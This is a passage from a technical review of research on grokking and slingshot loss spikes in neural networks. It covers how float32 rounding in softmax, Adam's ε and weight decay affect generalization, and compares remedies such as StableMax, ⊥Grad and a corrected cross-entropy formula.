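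The weight norm increased substantially while the StableMax networks grokked, so grokking doesn't require a falling norm, even though the norm usually falls under weight decay. This is a problem for any account in which shrinking the weights is the only way to generalize. Ziming Liu and colleagues' Goldilocks zone could still hold in a weaker form, since the useful range of norms might depend on the loss. The result also makes the rising norm in the 2022 slingshot runs less puzzling.

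Prieto and colleagues think weight decay works because it pulls the weights in the opposite direction to naïve loss minimization. At first, scaling up the weights lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty on large weights, so the network still overfits. Once the two effects balance, other changes to the weights can dominate. They trained a network on 200 MNIST digits with initial weights a hundred times the usual size. Without weight decay, every training example ended up in softmax collapse and learning stopped. With weight decay, the norm fell, some examples came out of collapse and test accuracy improved. The falling norm did matter in this experiment, plausibly because it let the network escape rounding error.

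Limited evidence also suggests that the same sort of circuit can form without weight decay. After the addition network grokked with StableMax, its output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered. The 2025 authors called this evidence very superficial and did not work out the network's full algorithm.

### Removing the delay

StableMax lets grokking happen but doesn't get rid of the long wait. For that, the group designed an optimizer called ⊥Grad, pronounced "ortho-grad", which removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

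∇⊥L = ∇L − (θ·∇L / θ·θ) θ

Here θ is the vector of all the weights and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. If the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (−1, −3), its component along the weights is (−1.8, −2.4). The optimizer uses the remainder, (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the weights. A small enough step against this remainder still lowers the loss.

A transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113 with the SGD version of ⊥Grad reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. On modular addition, ⊥Grad also generalized faster than AdamW with the best weight decay the group tried.

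These results support the claim that growth along the weights causes the delay, but they don't fully distinguish it from the weight-norm account. A small step at right angles to the weights barely changes their overall size, so the SGD version of ⊥Grad nearly holds the norm fixed. Ziming Liu and colleagues had already removed most of the delay by constraining the norm directly.

### Large ε and lost updates

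Prieto and colleagues found that learning sometimes stopped before Softmax Collapse because Adam's ε was too large relative to the tiny gradients late in training.

At a large margin m, the correct-class gradient is about e⁻ᵐ, which equals Adam's ε when m = ln(1/ε). This margin is 18.4 for ε = 10⁻⁸ and 11.5 for ε = 10⁻⁵. Softmax collapses in float32 at a margin of 16.6, so with the larger ε, Adam's steps begin to shrink well before rounding matters. These margins are only approximate because the gradient of an individual weight also depends on the network's features. Barron and colleagues later found that margins level off near ln(1/ε) with weight decay but keep rising without it.

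This strengthens the earlier doubt about the ε sweep by Thilak and colleagues, in which slingshots and grokking disappeared together. A large ε can stop grokking by itself, whether or not spikes occur.

Networks can generalize better with a moderate ε than with a very small one. Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, trained small networks on modular addition with a weight decay of 0.1 and varied ε from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹. On tasks of medium difficulty, generalization was best at around 10⁻⁴, a value at which the 2022 arithmetic runs had shown no slingshots. On harder tasks, performance got worse as ε approached 10⁻¹. These results don't settle what happens without weight decay, but they are another reason not to assume that ε affects only slingshots.

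The 2022 comparison with SGD has a similar weakness. Prieto and colleagues found that plain gradient descent has a second kind of absorption error, where an update is too small to change the weight. For a float32 weight of 0.1, any update below about 4 × 10⁻⁹ disappears. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight stops moving once its gradient falls below about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Adam largely avoids this by dividing its updates by the gradient's recent size. Thilak and colleagues' SGD runs used momentum, which makes steady updates larger, but their steps still shrank with the gradient. Those runs may have failed to generalize because they had almost stopped learning, whether or not spikes would have helped.

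### Could a slingshot undo the collapse?

Prieto and colleagues distinguish collapse from slingshots. Collapse happens in the softmax and prevents grokking, and it can affect a network trained with any optimizer, whereas slingshots appear only with adaptive optimizers and can allow grokking. The researchers suggest that slingshots might help by preventing complete collapse.

In the mechanism they sketched, collapse sets the gradients of some examples to zero, and Adam's second moment shrinks rapidly. Because Adam divides by the square root of this moment, it then makes a very large update, which moves the network away from full collapse. Some correct-class gradients return, and the network can learn again. This would explain how the unregularized networks of 2022 could grok even though collapse normally stops learning.

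The paper presented this as a conjecture and left open whether collapse causes slingshots. The main support was Nanda and colleagues' observation that slingshots can disappear in float64. The paper did not report how many examples were in collapse before and after a spike, which would have been a direct check. Escape is also not guaranteed, since in the paper's own AdamW runs the network trained on 40% of the addition table collapsed and stayed at chance.

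## Rounding error as the cause of the slingshot, 2026

Prieto and colleagues had suggested that slingshots might help a network recover from Softmax Collapse, but they did not show that collapse causes slingshots. In May 2026, Hanqing Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the University of Tokyo argued that it does. They said the rounding error that removes the correct-class gradient also sets off runaway growth in the weights and features, which ends in a loss spike. In October, Barron and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewrote the cross-entropy calculation to avoid the error, and the spikes disappeared.

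### How collapse leads to runaway growth

Because collapse removes only the correct-class gradient, the gradients on the logits add up to δ, the probability left on the wrong classes, instead of zero. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, δ is about 3.05 × 10⁻⁸.

Each class has its own row of weights in the final layer, and the gradient on that row is the logit gradient times the example's features. As long as the logit gradients cancel, training leaves the average row, W̄, where it is. After collapse, each update still pushes the wrong rows away from the features but no longer pulls the correct row toward them. The average row therefore drifts away from the mean feature vector, h̄, and this drift in turn changes the features. For gradient descent with learning rate μ and K classes, Hanqing Liu and colleagues derive

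W̄ ← W̄ − (μδ / K) h̄

h̄ ← h̄ − μδ W̄

Once the two vectors point in opposite directions, subtracting a small multiple of each from the other makes both longer. Each grows by a factor of 1 + μδ/√K per step. The group calls this Numerical Feature Inflation.

The growth is too slow to matter unless something amplifies the tiny gradients. With ten classes, a δ of 6 × 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of 0.001, the formula gives a doubling time of about 37 billion steps. Adam can multiply very small gradients by up to μ/ε, which is 100,000 at the usual settings, instead of by 0.001, and doubling then takes under 400 steps. This estimate is rough because the formula describes gradient descent, but it fits the absence of slingshots in the 2022 SGD runs.

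The derivation also assumes that the classes are equally common, that the features of each class cluster around evenly spaced centers, and that δ changes slowly. It treats the features as if training could adjust them directly, although they are the output of the layers below. The group accepts that this may be too simple for shallow networks.

Runaway growth alone does not cause a spike, because it adds the same large negative number to every logit and leaves the margins unchanged. But examples near a decision boundary have more probability on the wrong classes, so their features drift faster. The features within a class spread out until the margins of a few outliers shrink below the collapse threshold, and the correct-class gradients for those outliers suddenly return. The authors argue for this step in words but do not derive it.

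### The size of the fatal step

When the gradient returns, Adam is still dividing by the tiny gradients of the quiet period. Hanqing Liu and colleagues estimated the resulting step for a single weight, using a learning rate of 0.001 and averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.95. They measured an average gradient of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the spike and took the returning gradient to be 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, the size at which float32 stops rounding it away. Then

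average gradient = 0.9 × 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.46 × 10⁻⁸

root of second moment = √(0.95 × (3 × 10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷)²) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

step = 0.001 × 1.46 × 10⁻⁸ / (2.7 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴

(Their printed formula puts ε inside the square root, which would give about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Their figure of 4 × 10⁻⁴ matches the standard form of Adam used here.)

Updates to the network's classifier weights clustered around +4 × 10⁻⁴ and −4 × 10⁻⁴ at the spike, as estimated. One step earlier, they had averaged about 10⁻⁵. So many weights moved at once that the predictions became almost random. The estimate explains the jump from the previous step less well. If the earlier gradients had been steady at 3 × 10⁻⁹, the same formula would give a step of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ before the spike, more than twenty times the observed average. Gradients that differ between weights or keep changing sign might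 explain the difference.

The account is also weak on what follows the spike. The mean features and logits return to their earlier levels while the weight norms stay roughly constant, and the paper offers only a hypothesis for why: the large step may disrupt the match between the weights and the patterns in the inputs. In the paper's fully connected networks without normalization, the last-layer norm grew continuously. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales each example's features to a standard size, just before the classifier made the norm grow in steps, as it had in the 2022 slingshot experiments. Some of the paper's spikes therefore lack the norm plateau that Thilak and colleagues described as part of a slingshot.

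### Taking the rounding error away

Hanqing Liu and colleagues found the strongest evidence for a rounding cause by computing only the loss in float64. They left the network and optimizer unchanged, with the weights still in float32, and the spikes disappeared. Nanda had seen the same result in a small transformer before 2023. Liu and colleagues also ruled out underflow, in which a number is too small for the format to store. They limited the gap between the largest and smallest logits to 100, which prevents underflow in float32, but the spikes continued.

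To test whether the broken zero sum in particular caused the spikes, the group subtracted the average logit gradient from each class's gradient. This also eliminated the spikes. But in the example above, the subtraction changes the gradients to −1.02 × 10⁻⁸, 0.51 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.51 × 10⁻⁸, which both restores the zero sum and gives the correct class back a third of its missing gradient. The test therefore does not show which of the two changes removed the spikes.

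Batch normalization provides better evidence for the feedback loop. A batch normalization layer just before the classifier subtracts the mean of the features across the batch, which the loop is supposed to amplify. With this layer, the network trained without spikes even though its loss stayed at exactly zero, so collapse alone was evidently not enough to cause a spike. LayerNorm in the same position doesn't remove the shared mean, and it made the spikes come earlier.

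On CIFAR-10, the group trained a fully connected network, a Vision Transformer and two versions of the convolutional network VGG11, with five random seeds each, and all 20 runs spiked. ResNet18, another convolutional network, did not spike. Its δ kept falling quickly, which violates the condition for exponential growth. This plausibly explains why it didn't spike, but the group arrived at the explanation after seeing the result and did not test it by slowing the fall in δ.

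Another experiment replaced Adam with plain gradient descent once the training loss reached exactly zero, using a learning rate of 100,000 to match Adam's maximum amplification. The loss spiked at about the same epoch as under Adam but never recovered. Adaptive step sizes therefore seem unnecessary for the first spike, though they let the network recover and go through another cycle. The experiment does little to distinguish rounding from curvature as the cause, since gradient descent at that learning rate is unstable for any curvature above 0.00002. Repeating it in float64 would have separated the two explanations.

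Most of these image runs used the whole training set at every step. When the group trained VGG11 on batches of 256, about half the examples were in collapse after a million steps, but there were no spikes, apparently because the remaining examples kept Adam's divisor from shrinking too far. The mean features and logits still grew quickly. In a 110-million-parameter language model, about 4,000 of the 131,000 tokens in each step had exactly zero loss, many of them in predictable strings such as "example.org". Higher precision made logit growth worse in this model, with the mean logit reaching 498 with a float64 loss and 183 with a float32 loss. The group attributes this to the uneven frequency of words, which gives the average output row a large value even without rounding.

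### Rounding or curvature?

Hanqing Liu and colleagues reject the 2022 hypothesis that slingshots are an Edge of Stability effect. Their best evidence comes from a narrow network with a hidden dimension of 20. In float32, its loss oscillated early in training and spiked much later. In float64, the late spikes disappeared but the early oscillations remained, so the two had different causes in this network.

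They also prove that under cross-entropy the largest curvature falls to zero as the predicted probabilities approach the labels, and conclude that the curvature late in training is far below the stability limit of 2/μ. This argument is weaker, because 2/μ is the limit for gradient descent, whereas Adam's limit falls with its divisor. With the usual momentum constant of 0.9 and vanishing gradients, Adam's limit is 38ε/μ, or 0.00038 at the standard settings. Stability therefore depends on whether the curvature falls faster than the divisor.

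Fong and Yang's *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes a feedback loop that can make Adam unstable without rounding. While training is stable, gradients shrink, and so does the divisor Adam uses to scale its steps, which pushes the network toward the limit of stability. Beyond that limit, the steps overshoot, the gradients grow and the divisor recovers. Fong and Yang proved versions of this for simple loss functions. They also observed its telltale sign, successive gradients pointing in nearly opposite directions, in networks as large as GPT-2 medium. But the loss could keep falling smoothly during long stretches of these reversals, so being at the limit does not by itself produce a slingshot.

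Tang, Chen and Ziming Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, explain how a sharp spike can start from a very flat minimum. They too prove that the curvature vanishes, but also show that the flat region can be extremely narrow. The loss of a confident network is roughly a sum of terms e⁻ᵐ, where m is a margin, and a small step can make some of these terms grow enormously. If σ is the spread in the margins' rates of change along the step, then in their simplified model a step of 1/σ raises the loss by 65%, and a step five times as long raises it about 270,000-fold. In a transformer trained on modular division, 1/σ was about 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ just before a spike, and a typical update was longer, at 6.3 × 10⁻⁶.

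Tang and colleagues found repeated spikes in six settings when Adam's averaging window for squared gradients was long relative to its window for gradients. For the division transformer, with the decay constant for gradients at 0.9, they estimated from a fit that spikes begin when the constant for squared gradients exceeds about 0.73, well below the usual value of 0.999. They treat Numerical Feature Inflation as a separate mechanism.

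One of their six networks, a small transformer trained on Shakespeare, spiked even though they computed its loss in float64, so rounding is not the only cause of repeated late spikes under Adam. This doesn't make the curvature explanation for the 2022 runs credible again. All six networks had weight decay, and the division transformer's logit gaps averaged about 17 before the spike, close to the point where float32 precision fails. Both mechanisms could have contributed there.

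### A corrected loss and its effect on accuracy

Barron and colleagues fixed the rounding error without switching to float64. They replaced the usual formula for the correct-class gradient, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1, with the equivalent expression

−e⁻ᵐ / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Here the small number remains in the numerator even if the denominator rounds to 1. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, the gradient is now −3.05 × 10⁻⁸, the correct value. In float32, the formula stays accurate up to a margin of about 88, compared with 16.6 before.

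Their explanation of the spikes is simpler than Numerical Feature Inflation. They agree that the returning gradient is divided by a tiny number, but think weight decay or the leftover wrong-class gradients are enough to pull some margins back below the threshold. The corrected loss restores the missing gradient and the zero sum together, so its success fits both explanations.

The correction also gives a fairer test of whether the spikes help a network generalize, because it removes them without changing the mathematical loss. The team first trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1. The standard loss spiked repeatedly and gave an average test accuracy of 94% over five seeds, compared with 100% for the corrected loss. All five seeds also grokked faster without the spikes.

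The second test used a two-layer network without LayerNorm or weight decay, on the task a² + b² modulo 97. Both losses gave the same results until test accuracy reached 61%. Around step 1,250, the standard loss spiked and accuracy fell to 23%, while accuracy with the corrected loss kept rising to 85%. On a³ + b modulo 97, a spike cut accuracy from 60% to 21%. In the a² + b² runs, ε was 10⁻¹⁶, so Adam's divisor had almost no lower bound. Spikes might do less damage with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸.

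According to Barron and colleagues, the networks of Thilak and colleagues and of Prieto and colleagues belong to a third case, with LayerNorm before the output layer and no weight decay. LayerNorm cancels any change in the overall scale of its input. If the weights before it double in size, the logits stay the same, but a step of a given length changes the weights' direction only about half as much. A spike that inflates these weights therefore acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate, which could help the network settle on a better solution. This would explain why spikes seemed helpful in 2022, but the team reports no experiment to support it. Training with the corrected loss and deliberately lowering the learning rate would be an obvious test.

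They also compared their correction with the two earlier remedies, again on addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1. The table gives average test accuracy in float32 over three to five seeds.

| Loss calculation | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Corrected | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Zero-sum projection | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% |
| StableMax | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

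Zero-sum projection, the subtraction that Hanqing Liu and colleagues used, works fairly well at the default ε but fails at smaller values. With 31 classes, it returns only 1/31 of the missing gradient to the correct class, and margins stall near 19. StableMax reaches margins in the thousands but generalizes slightly less well than the corrected loss. Its accuracy varied by about two to five percentage points between seeds, so the small differences from the standard loss mean little. Prieto and colleagues also designed StableMax to make grokking possible without weight decay, which this comparison doesn't test.

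### Why a larger ε removes the spikes

The corrected loss let Barron and colleagues measure where margins settle without rounding error. With weight decay, margins stop growing when the shrinking of the weights balances Adam's updates toward larger logits. Those updates stay at nearly full size until the gradient, which is proportional to e⁻ᵐ at margin m, falls to around ε, so the balance should come at a margin of about ln(1/ε). For ε of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, the predicted margins are 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8, and the trained networks reached 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8.

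This explains why the default ε causes trouble when there is weight decay. The predicted margin of 18.4 is just above the float32 threshold of 16.6, so the standard loss collapses before the margin can settle. At ε = 10⁻⁷, the margin settles at about 16.1, below the threshold.

The rule cannot explain the 2022 sweep, because those runs had no weight decay to offset Adam's updates and stop the margins from rising. In Hanqing Liu and colleagues' runs without weight decay, spikes became rarer at ε = 10⁻⁶, where the rule would predict a safe margin of 13.8, but disappeared only at 10⁻⁵.

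Hanqing Liu and colleagues explain the slingshot without relying on weight decay. A larger ε limits how much Adam can amplify a returning gradient. In their single-weight estimate, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ cuts the step at the spike from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and raising it to 10⁻⁵ cuts the step to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The same limit slows the runaway growth before the spike, so a large ε might postpone slingshots past the end of a run instead of preventing them. A large ε also slows ordinary late learning, so this explanation doesn't resolve the old doubt about the ε sweep.

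### The missing division run

The best test of the 2022 claim about grokking would be to remove the spikes from the original division task, without adding weight decay, and see whether the network still generalizes. Hanqing Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 without weight decay, and test accuracy rose in steps with the spikes, reaching 100% after 500,000 steps. (Their list of settings gives 100,000.) They suggest that each spike moves the network toward a flatter solution that generalizes better. But they report test accuracy on division only for runs with spikes, not for float64 runs. They also switched off LayerNorm in their main runs, which matters if Barron and colleagues are right about how spikes help.

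The related papers don't fill this gap. Barron and colleagues did not use division, and Tang and colleagues trained on it with a weight decay of 0.5. Hanqing Liu and colleagues credit *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) with finding that float64 reduces slingshots. That paper is mainly about speeding up grokking by giving a large network the input representations learned by a smaller one. Xu and colleagues saw accuracy oscillate in their runs and linked this to slingshots and high learning rates. They kept the settings because such oscillations are thought to help generalization. Their main experiments covered addition, multiplication and parity.

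The closest substitute is the a² + b² experiment, where a network with neither weight decay nor spikes reached 85% test accuracy. It shows that an unregularized network trained with cross-entropy can largely generalize without slingshots. But that network had a different design from the 2022 division transformer and a much smaller ε. It had also reached 61% after about 1,250 steps, whereas the transformer took 100,000 steps to begin improving. A direct comparison would require training that transformer twice, once with the standard loss and once with the corrected loss, with everything else unchanged. Hanqing Liu and colleagues' arithmetic runs took about an hour each.
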